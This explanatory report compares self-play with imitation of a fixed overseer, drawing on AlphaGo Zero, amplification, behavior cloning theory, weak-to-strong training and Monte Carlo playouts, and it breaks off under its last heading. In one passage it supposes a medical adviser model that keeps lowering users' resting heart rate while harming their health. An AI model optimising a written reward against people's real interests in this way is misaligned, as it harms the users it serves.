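# Does simulated self-play provide a learning signal that imitation of a fixed overseer cannot?

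## The question and the argument behind it

Imitation and self-play are two ways of training a program to act well. In imitation, the program learns to copy an expert from records of what the expert did. In self-play, the program plays against copies or earlier versions of itself and learns from how the games end. For example, a Go program trained by imitation receives thousands of positions from human games, each with the move that the human chose. A Go program trained by self-play chooses the moves for both sides, without seeing any human moves, and is told only who won at the end of the game. The question is whether a program can learn anything from those results that it could not learn from the expert's moves.

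A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; a Go policy might open in the upper right corner with probability 0.3. An *overseer* is the person or system whose behaviour or judgment supplies the training data, such as a professional whose games the program studies. The overseer is *fixed* if their ability stays the same while the learner improves. A *demonstration* is a record of what the overseer did in a situation, such as capturing two stones in a particular position. *Imitation* means training a policy to predict and reproduce demonstrations, so that it would also capture those two stones. In *self-play*, one program plays both Black and White. The *result* is the win, loss, draw or score at the end of the game, such as a win for White by half a point. A *learning signal* is whatever in the training data indicates how a learner should change its behaviour,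 and the dispute is about which signals each method can supply.

The *value* of a position is the expected result when a given policy plays on from there. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a position from which the policy wins three games in four has the value 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. In symbols, v_π(s) = E[z | s, π], where s is the position, π the policy and z the result. The value depends on the policy because the same position can be a certain win between professionals and an even chance between beginners.

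### A remark about simulated Go

A forum exchange about AlphaGo Zero contains a compact version of the argument for self-play. AlphaGo Zero is a Go program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented in October 2017. DeepMind's earlier Go programs were first trained on thousands of human games. AlphaGo Zero, as Silver and Hassabis explained in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), began with random play and learned only from games against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search through possible continuations uses both to find better moves. Training then adjusts the network to better match the search's choices and predict the actual winners.

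A day later, Paul Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, compared the program with his own proposal for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. *Amplification* means combining many calls to a model, often under an overseer's direction, to get better answers than one call gives. In his scheme, a weak policy, A, learns to predict what the whole system will eventually decide. Many calls to A, for instance one for each piece of a hard question, produce a better decision than one call would, and A then learns to reach that decision directly. Christiano argued that the search in AlphaGo Zero serves as the amplification step.

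Christiano wanted the comparison to hold because it might let researchers avoid writing a reward function. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to collect a reward, needs such a function, and he saw no clear source for one that faithfully tracks what people care about. If researchers could find a way to improve a policy while keeping it aligned, they could repeat that step many times, much as AlphaGo Zero repeats its search.

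Under the January 2019 repost of Christiano's essay on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Charlie Steiner doubted the parallel. He argued that search works in Go because somebody eventually wins, which keeps the program's predictions from departing from reality, while A can only search through its own model of the human. He then added an edit saying he had misunderstood Christiano, though Christiano still agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded". Another commenter, Gurkenglas, later asked whether A is also grounded in reality, since the chain of consultation eventually ends with no further A to ask.

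Steiner granted the point for the stage at which the system gets its training data, but he located the difference in the simulation, or amplification, stage. He wrote that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move badly or at random, and that this gives "a signal that A doesn't have access to". He meant this to hold also for HCH, Christiano's name for an idealised human who can consult copies of themselves.

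Steiner claimed only that one step of one training scheme lacks something that the corresponding step in AlphaGo Zero has. He did not argue that imitation is useless, or that a learner can never outplay the person it copies. The overseer in the system he had in mind is not even fixed, because amplification is supposed to make it stronger as A improves.

Christiano's essay describes AlphaGo Zero's search as using a "rollout" to see who wins. A rollout, or *playout*, is one simulated continuation from a position to the end of the game. In an undated post in *fig's shortform*, fig pointed out that the search has no rollouts, which matches DeepMind's own account. A simulation inside the search normally stops partway, and the network's estimate of the winner is used in place of the result. The rules determine the winner only if the simulation reaches the end of the game. The network learns who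 actually won mostly from complete self-play games, which are its training data. Steiner's distinction between gathering data and simulating is therefore less clear in AlphaGo Zero than his remark suggests, because the simulated games are the data. His main point still seems to hold: the program can produce any number of these games, and no overseer has to say who won them.

Silver and Sutton (2025) make a much larger claim than Steiner's. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that imitating humans is enough to reach competence in many things but probably cannot, on its own, produce superhuman ability across many important subjects. (David Silver led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton helped pioneer reinforcement learning.) New theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human data, they reason, so to find them a learner needs data from its own interaction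 with the world, which keeps improving as the learner does. Silver has left DeepMind to found a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, which is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he regards language models as fundamentally limited because they rest on human knowledge. In April 2026 the company raised a seed round of $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. This investment doesn't show that the argument is sound, but it means that much now depends on whether what is plainly true of Go is also true of many other subjects.

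### Four premises

The general argument, that self-play supplies a learning signal which imitation of a fixed overseer cannot, needs four premises:

1. Every finished game has a result, however badly the players played.
2. The rules settle the result, and nobody's opinion enters into it.
3. A learner can turn results into better moves.
4. The demonstrations of a fixed overseer contain nothing that the overseer neither knows nor does.

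If all four hold, a learner can discover through self-play that a move is good even though the overseer never plays it and would not have thought of it. The learner could not discover this through any amount of copying.

In Go, the engineers had to make sure that every game had a result. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues note in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the scores humans use, under Chinese, Japanese or Korean rules, are not well defined if a game stops before the players have resolved the boundaries of their territories. Two random players may never resolve them. The team therefore trained the program with Tromp-Taylor scoring, a formal rule that gives a score for any arrangement of stones. They also stopped any game that reached 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board, and scored the final position. They used Chinese rules for tournament and evaluation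 games. These choices made the premise true for every training game, even one between random players.

The idea that only the rules decide needs a similar qualification. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned games when its search's estimate of its position fell below a threshold, so in those games the estimate replaced the official score. To check this, the team switched resignation off in 10% of self-play games and played them to the end, and it set the threshold so that games which the program resigned but could have won stayed below 5%. The shortcut is minor, and the full games keep its errors in check. Outside games, though, it is far more common for an estimate to replace a result that is too hard to obtain.

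A program can use game results to find better moves by averaging over many games. A single result is weak evidence about any one move, since the winner of a game between beginners has usually made plenty of blunders. Suppose that a program has random players continue a position a thousand times after move *a* and a thousand times after move *b*, and that Black wins 540 of the first batch and 480 of the second. Under random play, *a* then appears to have the higher value for Black. *Policy improvement* means changing a policy so that it chooses actions with higher value under the old policy, which here means playing *a* more often. Because the values are measured under the old policy, a move that does well against random opponents may do badly against competent ones. One round of improvement therefore does not make a strong player, and the argument relies on repetition. The argument also relies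 on the kind of game. Silver and colleagues describe their approach as most directly applicable to *zero-sum* games (one player's gain is the other's loss) with perfect information (both players see everything on the board).

"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" is more cautious about the limits of demonstrations than some later enthusiasts, saying only that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn to replicate it. As a test, a network of the same design was trained on a large set of human games. It predicted human moves better than the self-play network but played worse, as the argument would lead one to expect. However, the human game records included the winners, and the imitating network learned to predict those too, though with a low weight on that part of its training. Strictly, a demonstration records only what the overseer did, so the winner is extra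 information. The imitating network still had no results from games it had played itself, and no training procedure that used such results to correct its moves. The experiment therefore separates self-play from imitation less cleanly than the argument does.

Under the premise about demonstrations, a learner can build only on what the demonstrations contain, but it may still surpass its teacher. A program that copies a thousand professionals has access to more than any one of them knows, and it may fail to copy their lapses of attention.

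### Where the premises weaken

Board games satisfy the first three premises almost by construction. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for very fast gains in AI capability, but conceded that "Go is a closed system allowing for self-play". Silver and Sutton similarly concede that programs that learned in simulators mastered closed problems with "singular, precisely defined rewards" but did not progress to open-ended problems with multiple, seemingly ill-defined rewards.

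When a program gives medical advice, the conversation has no final position and no rule for picking a winner. An expert can rate the advice, but the rating is an opinion. Silver and Sutton think that relying on such ratings usually puts a firm limit on the learner's performance, because it cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. They call these ratings "prejudgement" because the rater gives them before the consequences are known. They propose grounded rewards instead, which are signals that come from the environment, such as resting heart rate, exam results or the measured strength of a material.

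That helps, but these signals are still less clear-cut than a win or loss in Go. Silver and Sutton count some human reports as grounded, such as whether a person who has eaten a cake found it tasty. Such a report is better evidence than a verdict on the recipe because it concerns a consequence, but it is still one person's opinion. A heart rate is a measurable fact, but whether it is the right one to reward is also a matter of opinion, and Silver and Sutton themselves suggest that users should guide the choice of signals and correct it through feedback.

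Turning results into better moves gets harder too, mainly because a perfect simulator is no longer available. A Go program can play millions of games in a few days because the rules of Go simulate the game perfectly. Nobody can replay a patient's last six months a thousand times under each of two diets. A program could learn a model of the world and practise inside that, as Silver and Sutton propose, but errors in the model would then become errors in the results. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Khurram Javed hold that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so every approximation of it needs continual updating.

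An expert's records contain only what the expert knows and does, whether the subject is Go or medicine, so the premise about demonstrations does not depend on games. One can doubt, however, that the overseer has to stay fixed, and Christiano's proposal is an attempt to ensure that it changes.

### Demonstrating, judging and writing the rules

People who disagree about whether a program learned "without humans" often have different human jobs in mind. An overseer can demonstrate what to do, judge which of two moves or answers is better, or write rules that define winning in advance and leave the rest to the program. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei) describes humans doing the first two jobs, supplying a training signal "by demonstrating or judging performance", and adds that this fails when a task is too complicated for a human to evaluate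 directly. Writing the rules is easy to overlook because it doesn't require the overseer to evaluate any performance.

Demonstrating, judging and writing the rules call for different abilities, so they limit the learner differently. A demonstrator must play well. A judge only has to recognise good play, which is often easier, just as most people can tell a good meal from a bad one even if they can't cook well. Someone who writes the rules of Go needs neither ability.

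AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human demonstrations or human judges. Silver and Hassabis wrote that the method is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", which is fair if "knowledge" means knowledge of how to play. But Silver and colleagues list what they gave the program, starting with perfect knowledge of the rules, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished game. Kahn writes, in his report on Silver's company, that in reinforcement learning generally the model learns to maximise a reward that the person training it sets. Self-play can free a learner from an overseer's skill at the game, but a person still has to define what counts as a win.

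In Go that decision is harmless, because all anyone wants from a Go program is for it to win. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observed that people often see no distinction between alignment and capability in a Go-playing AI and measure its success on a single axis. A medical adviser's capability and alignment need separate axes, because it could become steadily better at lowering its users' resting heart rate while becoming steadily worse for their health. Every result it learned from would still be correct under the rule somebody wrote.

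## What imitation of a fixed overseer can teach

To test the premise about demonstrations, it helps to work out what a perfect imitator of a fixed overseer would learn. Suppose the records show that the overseer played move a₁ in position s₁, a₂ in s₂ and so on, up to aₙ in sₙ. Imitation looks for the policy π that makes these moves as probable as possible, so it maximises

log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π(aₙ | sₙ).

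*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses this objective as "log-loss behavior cloning" and notes that language models that generate text one token at a time are trained with it too.

With unlimited records, the overseer's own policy scores best. Suppose that in some position the overseer correctly captures two stones 70% of the time and blunders the other 30%. A learner with the same 70/30 split scores 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61 per record on average. A learner that captures 99% of the time would play better Go but score only 0.7 ln 0.99 + 0.3 ln 0.01 = −1.39. In general, the average score equals a term that depends only on the overseer, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two policies that is zero only when they are identical. Training therefore pushes the learner to blunder exactly as often as the overseer does. The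 score doesn't depend on who won, which helps explain how the human-trained Go network could predict human moves better than AlphaGo Zero and still play worse.

### How mistakes compound

A real learner has limited records and falls short of this optimum, and one mistake can lead to others. For example, a program that copies a driver who always stays in the middle of the road has no demonstration of how to get back if it steers badly and drifts towards the verge.

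Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classic bound on this damage, which they credit to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the overseer reaches, then over T steps it can make as many as εT² extra mistakes. Roughly, the learner has T chances to err, each with probability ε, and each error can cause mistakes on up to T steps. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100, which is every step of the run, so it guarantees nothing.

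Mistakes also accumulate in cases milder than the worst case. A paper co-authored by Ross and Bagnell gives a formula from Kääriäinen for a sequence in which each output depends on the one before. For example, a program might be meant to alternate between 0 and 1 by always writing the opposite of its last symbol. After one mistake, it stays out of step until another mistake corrects it. With a 1% error rate, the formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps, compared with the one mistake that the error rate might suggest.

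As a remedy, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first imitates the overseer's recorded actions. It then acts for itself, and the overseer labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken there. The learner adds these labels to its data, retrains on all of it, and repeats the process. In the driving example, the driver would now have to show what to do at the verge.

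With such corrections, the bound becomes uεT, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the learner reaches. The factor u is the most mistakes that one wrong action can add if the overseer takes over straight afterwards. If the overseer can recover from any slip with about one extra mistake, u is about 1 and the bound in the example is about 1 × 0.01 × 100 = 1 extra mistake. If a slip sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. DAgger's overseer has to answer more questions but doesn't become more capable, so they still count as fixed.

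Foster and colleagues have since narrowed the apparent advantage of corrections. They analyze the probability p that the learner differs from the overseer anywhere in a run. If a run can earn at most R, the learner loses at most pR on average, because the two behave identically in all the other runs. Suppose each of the 100 steps is worth one point. A 1% error rate per step might mean that the learner errs at every step of one run in a hundred and matches the overseer in the rest, so that p = 0.01 and the average loss is at most 1. If the errors are independent, p is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, and the average loss could be as high as 63.

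The old inequality remains correct for a given ε, but the revision concerns how many demonstrations a learner needs. Suppose the overseer always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner uses one set of parameters for all steps, and some setting of those parameters reproduces the overseer's policy exactly. Then, for a given number of demonstrated runs, the learner's shortfall grows only in proportion to T, even if the overseer never corrects it. Foster and colleagues also prove that corrections cannot improve on this in general. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to allow for length, longer runs did not increase the learner's shortfall.

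Human players vary their moves, though, and imitating an overseer who does so can still require a number of demonstrations that grows with T² in the worst case, with or without corrections. Games like Go are easier because only the final result counts, so R doesn't grow with the number of moves. The assumption most likely to fail is that the learner can reproduce the overseer's policy. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that corrections may well help in practice for reasons their theory leaves out.

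Compounding error is therefore a weak argument for self-play. The bounds limit how far a learner falls below the overseer, and more demonstrations or well-placed corrections can shrink that gap without any record of who won.

### Copying a crowd

A learner can also outperform its overseers, at least when it learns from the records of many of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict, character by character, the records of chess games from the website Lichess. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500, with stronger players rated higher. They then varied the *sampling temperature*, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable choices. At temperature 1 it chooses moves with the probabilities it has learned, and near 0 it almost always makes the most probable move.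 Near 0, the networks trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

At temperature 1, a model that imitates several players should not outperform the best of them. Zhang and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. A perfect imitator then plays each move with the average of the players' probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best player's.

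Two invented positions show when a lower temperature helps. In the first, 40% of players find the right move and 10% choose each of six wrong moves. A copy at temperature 1 is right 40% of the time, but a copy that always plays the most common move is always right. In the second, 50% of players fall into the same trap, 40% find the right move and 10% play something else. The copy at temperature 1 is still right 40% of the time, but the copy that plays the most common move is always wrong. Training it on more games by the same players would only reinforce this error.

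So a low temperature removes mistakes that vary between players and reinforces the ones they share. The chess results fit this account. Near temperature 0, the network trained on the weakest players chose the move that the chess engine Stockfish ranked first 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at temperature 1. Stockfish's estimate of its average chance of winning rose from 37.8% to 40.0%, mostly because of large gains in a few positions. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Those players' moves varied less in the positions that came up often enough to measure. Zhang and colleagues suspect that random lapses explain why 1000-rated players are weaker than 1500-rated players, but not why 1500-rated players are weaker than 2000-rated players.

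These networks were still fairly weak. The lowest Stockfish setting in the tests had a rating of about 1550, and the network trained on the weakest players would likely lose to it more often than not. The training records also included the result of each game. In the format the paper shows, the result comes after the last move, so a network could not use it to choose a move during play. But learning to predict the result may have helped the network represent who was ahead.

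Later work partly supports the idea that a weak player resembles a good player with random lapses. *Chessformer* (2026) trained networks of different sizes to predict human moves and found that accuracy for weak players levels off at around 50%. Larger networks barely help, and most of the remaining error seems to come from the players' own inconsistency. But the idea also requires weak players to choose the right move more often than any single wrong one, and inconsistency alone doesn't guarantee that.

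*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outdo its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. The chess experiment was an example of denoising. Selection is close to another case that Zhang and colleagues had proved, in which each expert is reliable in one area and guesses elsewhere. Because the guesses are spread over different answers, the most common answer in each area comes from the expert who knows it. Generalization, as the name suggests, would go further than picking the best answer already given. Abreu and colleagues studied all three with simulated experts who each know part of a network of facts, and found that several aspects of diversity in the data help.

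The chess result does not refute the premise about demonstrations, but that premise supports less than one might think. A learner can become stronger than every player it copies, even if some of those players also made each good move it makes. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise.

### Students that already know the answer

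A strong model may also do better than a weak overseer because it has already learned more. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) had small language models label examples, then trained much larger models, the students, on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained the same large models on correct labels, and measured how much of the performance gap between the small supervisor and the correctly trained model the student closed. If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the correctly trained model gets 80%, and the student gets 70%, the student has closed half the gap.

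Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different margins. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, the share ranged from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

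The students did copy some of their supervisors' errors. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right, and the real students agreed more often than that. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

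Burns and colleagues attribute this extra performance to the student's earlier training rather than to the weak labels. The student had already learned most of what the task required, so the supervisor only had to elicit it. GPT-4 had trained on a great deal of text written by people before a small model labelled anything for it, so in effect it had many overseers, and the weak supervisor was only the last. Burns and colleagues worry that the earlier training data may have contained tasks much like the test tasks, which would inflate the results. As a check, they used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise models that had learned from images without labels, and these students still recovered roughly 40% to 60% of the gap.

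In *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) are less hopeful about simple training on weak labels. In their mathematical model, a student that stays close to its old behaviour fails to learn the new task, while one that fits the labels closely learns their errors. Whatever the balance, the student's error can't fall below a certain minimum. This is consistent with the experiments, because a student with some unavoidable error can still make fewer mistakes than its supervisor.

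They also show how to avoid this limit, using an example where a strong model should learn to talk like a pirate. Falcon-7B, the weak model, answers in pirate style that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. Training the strong model on such answers teaches it both the style and the mistakes. If GPT-3.5 instead sees several of the weak answers as examples and writes its own, it takes only the style from them and correctly names Paul Newman, a fact it had already learned.

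### Teachers with an advantage in training

In weak-to-strong training the student knows more than the teacher, but one can also give the teacher information that the student never sees. *Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2025) did this with LEAP, a form of DAgger for language models. The paper tested LEAP on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The student was the small model Llama3-8B, and the teacher was GPT-4o. During training, the teacher could see where the objects were and which actions were best, and it corrected the student's failed attempts.

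Without this information, the trained student completed 91.8% of the test tasks and GPT-4o completed 65.7%. The title *Better Than Your Teacher* is accurate for this comparison. When it corrected the student, however, GPT-4o had the mug's location, so the result is no evidence that a learner can get more from demonstrations than the demonstrator knows. On interactive coding tasks, where the teacher had access to the program's tests, the student led by only 71.8% to 71.3%.

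The teacher also has to use its hidden information carefully. If it walks straight to shelf 3 because it was given the mug's location, nothing the student observes explains the move, so the student cannot apply it in another kitchen. If it recommends looking first where people usually keep mugs, the student can follow the same advice elsewhere. Choudhury and Sodhi found that the student succeeded on about 5% of tasks when corrections relied too heavily on the hidden information, 73% when they used it minimally, and 91% when they struck a balance between the two. Even LEAP uses some information about outcomes, because it asks the teacher to correct failed runs, which first have to be identified as failures.

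Chess engines have a different advantage, which is time to search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the engine Stockfish 16's evaluations of positions and legal moves from 10 million games, a dataset of 15 billion data points. The trained player chooses moves without explicit search and reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

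This is imitation of a fixed overseer, and it produced a player that few humans could beat. The overseer, Stockfish, evaluates a position by searching a great many continuations, and the network learned to predict the result of that search. The labels also contained more information than a record of Stockfish's chosen moves would have, because they included values for moves it did not choose. However, the network remained weaker than Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues write that perfect distillation "is still beyond reach". The network learned much of what the search had found, but imitation gave it no way to find more.

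*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) starts from this limit. It uses self-play to try to improve one of the strongest chess networks that play without search, a version of Chessformer from the Leela Chess Zero project. The project had trained the network on games that a searching program played against itself. One part of the network learned to copy how often the search visited each move, and another learned to predict the results of the games, so results had already helped to shape this "imitator". When the network plays without search, it also reaches positions that the searching program would have avoided, which is the same problem the driver had at the verge.

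Only one version of further self-play improved on the starting network at every depth of forced checkmate, and it kept exploration close to the moves the network already rated as likely. Unrestrained self-play made the network better at short mates but much worse at long ones, with performance on mates at depth five falling to 0.07 times the original level. In this case, the network learned something from results that it had not learned from copying, but without the limit on exploration it also lost much of what it had learned from copying.

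*From Imitation to Interaction* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment with the card game Schnapsen. Networks trained on a fixed set of recorded games won only 29% to 42% of their games against bots that search. A network trained by reinforcement learning beat some strong versions of those bots, though not in all settings. The training methods differed in several ways at once, so the paper is right to be cautious about attributing the difference to imitation itself.

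### Copying winners, and self-play without winners

Some methods that count as imitation owe much of their success to information about outcomes. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) has two equally strong agents play each other, estimates how often each step leads to a win, and discards the steps whose win rate falls below a threshold. A model then learns to copy the remaining steps. This raised the model's win rate considerably, but the benefit was smaller when the agents it copied were far stronger than it was.

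The model in that experiment still learns by plain imitation, but the selection changes what it imitates. In the position discussed earlier, 50 players in a hundred fall into a trap and 40 find the right move. If players who find the right move win 60% of the time and everyone else wins 30%, keeping only the winners' moves leaves 24 records of the right move, 15 of the trap and 3 of other moves. The right move is now the most common, so a model trained to copy these records will play it at low temperature. The selection adds no new demonstrations, but it corrects a mistake that copying every player's moves could not, because the results contain information that the moves alone do not.

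SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, is the reverse case, a method that is called self-play but uses no results. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for language models, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, have analysed what it does. Each round starts with a prompt x and a demonstrated answer y, and the previous version of the model, πₖ, writes an answer y′ of its own. Training then looks for the new policy π that maximises the average of

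σ( β log [π(y | x) / πₖ(y | x)] − β log [π(y′ | x) / πₖ(y′ | x)] ),

where β is a positive constant and σ is a function that never decreases as its input grows. The expression is larger when the new version makes the demonstrated answer more probable than πₖ did, and the model's own answer less probable.

The model competes against its earlier self in a sense, but the demonstration wins by definition. Once πₖ gives answers with the same probabilities as the overseer, neither y nor y′ is systematically preferable, and the model has nothing left to learn. Li and colleagues classify SPIN as adversarial imitation, in which a reward model learns to tell the overseer's behaviour from the learner's while the learner is trained to make the two indistinguishable. Under their assumptions, SPIN minimises a statistical distance between the model and the overseer, which for the standard version is again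 the Kullback–Leibler divergence. One of those assumptions is that the model can match the overseer. Their guarantee also applies to the average of the versions from all rounds, whereas people use the last version.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, three rounds of SPIN performed about as well as ordinary imitation. With the model Qwen3-4B, SPIN scored 55.1 on the science questions of the ARC Challenge, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of demonstrations scored 54.5. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, SPIN scored 68.3 and ordinary fine-tuning 69.7. Li and colleagues also point out that a demonstrated answer is sometimes no better than the model's own, or partly worse. SPIN doesn't use any result that would show this, so it still pushes the model away from its own answer and towards the demonstration.

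## Why games between random players are informative

The result of a game can be informative even if neither player knows how to play. Abramson (1990) used this idea in *Expected-outcome* to build a general method of evaluating positions. In his expected-outcome model, a position's value is the average result when both sides move at random until the game ends. This is the value v_π(s) from the start of the report, where the policy π gives every legal move the same probability.

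A program can estimate this number from random playouts without understanding the game. Game programs had usually evaluated positions by features that people chose, such as the number of pieces on each side. Abramson showed that a simple random sampler could beat a standard evaluator at Othello. In earlier experiments, *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions* (Abramson and Korf, 1987) found that exact averages led to quite good decisions in games small enough to search completely. In large games, estimates from random samples still produced reasonable play.

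The average result under random play may be far from the value under good play. But James, Konidaris and Rosman (2017) point out in *An Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* that a program choosing a move only needs to rank the moves correctly. In one of their examples, a walker moves along a line of squares, loses a point with each step, and stops at the last square. If the squares run from 0 to 10, a walker who starts at square 5 and heads straight for the end needs 5 steps, while one who steps left or right at random needs 80 on average. The figures are 4 and 68 from square 6, and 6 and 90 from square 4. The random walks greatly exaggerate the distance, but they still correctly rank a step right above a step left.

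### Moves that help at any time

It is less obvious that random games should rank moves correctly in Go. The reason given in *Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) is that some moves are good whenever they are played. If a stone on a certain point keeps a group of Black's stones alive, it helps Black whether it is played on move 5 or move 50. Black therefore scores better on average in the random games where Black gets that point than in those where White does, even though the other moves are random.

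Brügmann's program, Gobble, relied on this directly. It valued each move at the average score of all the games in which a player made it at any stage. After 10,000 games from an empty 9x9 board, the central point was worth 5.2 points to Black, while points on the edge were worth between 0.9 and 3.4. Gobble had thus found the Go rule of thumb that moves near the centre of such a board are usually better than moves on the edge.

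Brügmann rated Gobble at about 25 kyu on the 9x9 board, based on only twenty games at various handicaps against a much stronger program, Many Faces of Go. A lower kyu number means a stronger player. He estimated that a human beginner is typically 30 to 35 kyu after a few games, and that a program that plays random moves is worse than 50 kyu.

Brügmann gave Gobble the rules of Go and almost no other knowledge of the game. He did add a ban on filling in one of a group's last two eyes, the enclosed empty points that make a group impossible to capture. He argued that this ban adds very little knowledge, because a player who obeys it and otherwise moves at random is still hopeless. The games were also not uniformly random. Each side kept a list of moves ordered by their average score so far and played down the list, with random swaps that became rarer as the games went on. Gobble's rating is therefore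 evidence about games that start out almost random and become less so. Bouzy and Helmstetter later built Go programs on uniformly random moves, again with a ban on playing inside eyes. *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) calls these the first competitive Go programs of this kind.

### A game small enough to solve

In a small enough game, we can work out exactly what can be learned from the results of random games. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The winning strategy is to leave a multiple of three. If the opponent then takes one stone, the player takes two, and vice versa, so the player leaves a multiple of three every turn until the pile is empty.

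Now let both players choose at random between one stone and two, except that with one stone left they must take it. Write W(n) for the chance that the player to move wins with n stones left. After the move it is the opponent's turn, so the mover wins whenever the opponent fails to:

W(n) = 1 − (W(n−1) + W(n−2))/2.

The recursion starts from W(1) = 1 and W(0) = 0, because at zero stones the opponent has just taken the last one. It then gives W(2) = 1 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, W(3) = 1 − (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.25, and so on.

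| Stones left | W(n) | Winning move | Playouts per move to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 1 | take 1 | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | take 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | none | – |
| 4 | 0.625 | take 1 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.5625 | take 2 | 12 |
| 6 | 0.4063 | none | – |
| 7 | 0.5156 | take 1 | 80 |
| 8 | 0.5391 | take 2 | 160 |
| 9 | 0.4727 | none | – |
| 10 | 0.4941 | take 1 | 450 |
| 11 | 0.5166 | take 2 | 4,300 |
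| 12 | 0.4946 | none | – |
| 13 | 0.4944 | take 1 | 4,100 |

A program can use these numbers by choosing the move that leaves the opponent with the lower W. With five stones, it can leave four (W = 0.625) or three (W = 0.25), so it takes two. This rule finds the winning move in every winnable position up to 13 stones, although the random players who produced the averages never aimed to leave multiples of three.

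The rule first fails at 14 stones. The winning move leaves 12, which scores 0.4946, and the losing move leaves 13, which scores 0.4944, so the program chooses the losing move. Let D(n) = W(n) − 1/2 be the distance from an even chance. The formula for W then becomes D(n) = −(D(n−1) + D(n−2))/2. D(n) oscillates around zero with a period of about 3.25 stones, and each additional stone multiplies the size of the swings by about 0.71. The winning pattern repeats every 3 stones, so the averages drift out of step with it. By 14 stones the drift is large enough to reverse the ranking of the two moves.

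*The Expected-Outcome Model of Two-Player Games* (1987) used a slightly different average, the chance that a randomly chosen end point of the game is a win. From three stones, the possible games are one-one-one, one-two and two-one, and the first player wins only one-one-one, so the chance is one in three. Playouts instead estimate how often random players reach that win, which is a quarter of the time, because the first two moves must both take a single stone.

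A program that doesn't know W has to estimate it from a limited number of playouts, and chance can make the worse move look better. The usual measure of this chance error is the standard error, which for a winning rate p after N playouts is √(p(1−p)/N). To put two moves with rates p₁ and p₂ two standard errors apart, each move needs

N = 4[p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

playouts. At four stones the rates are 0.25 and 0.5, so N is 28, or about 30. At 13 stones the difference is only 0.022 and N is about 4,100. At 14 stones the program would need roughly 34 million playouts per move, and they would only make it more confident in the losing move.

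A learner that copies the random players does not learn which moves are better. A perfect copy also plays at random, and lowering the sampling temperature doesn't help, because the players take one stone exactly as often as two. The moves differ only in their results. With four stones left, random players win 75% of the time after taking one stone and 50% after taking two.

### Why acting on the averages improves play

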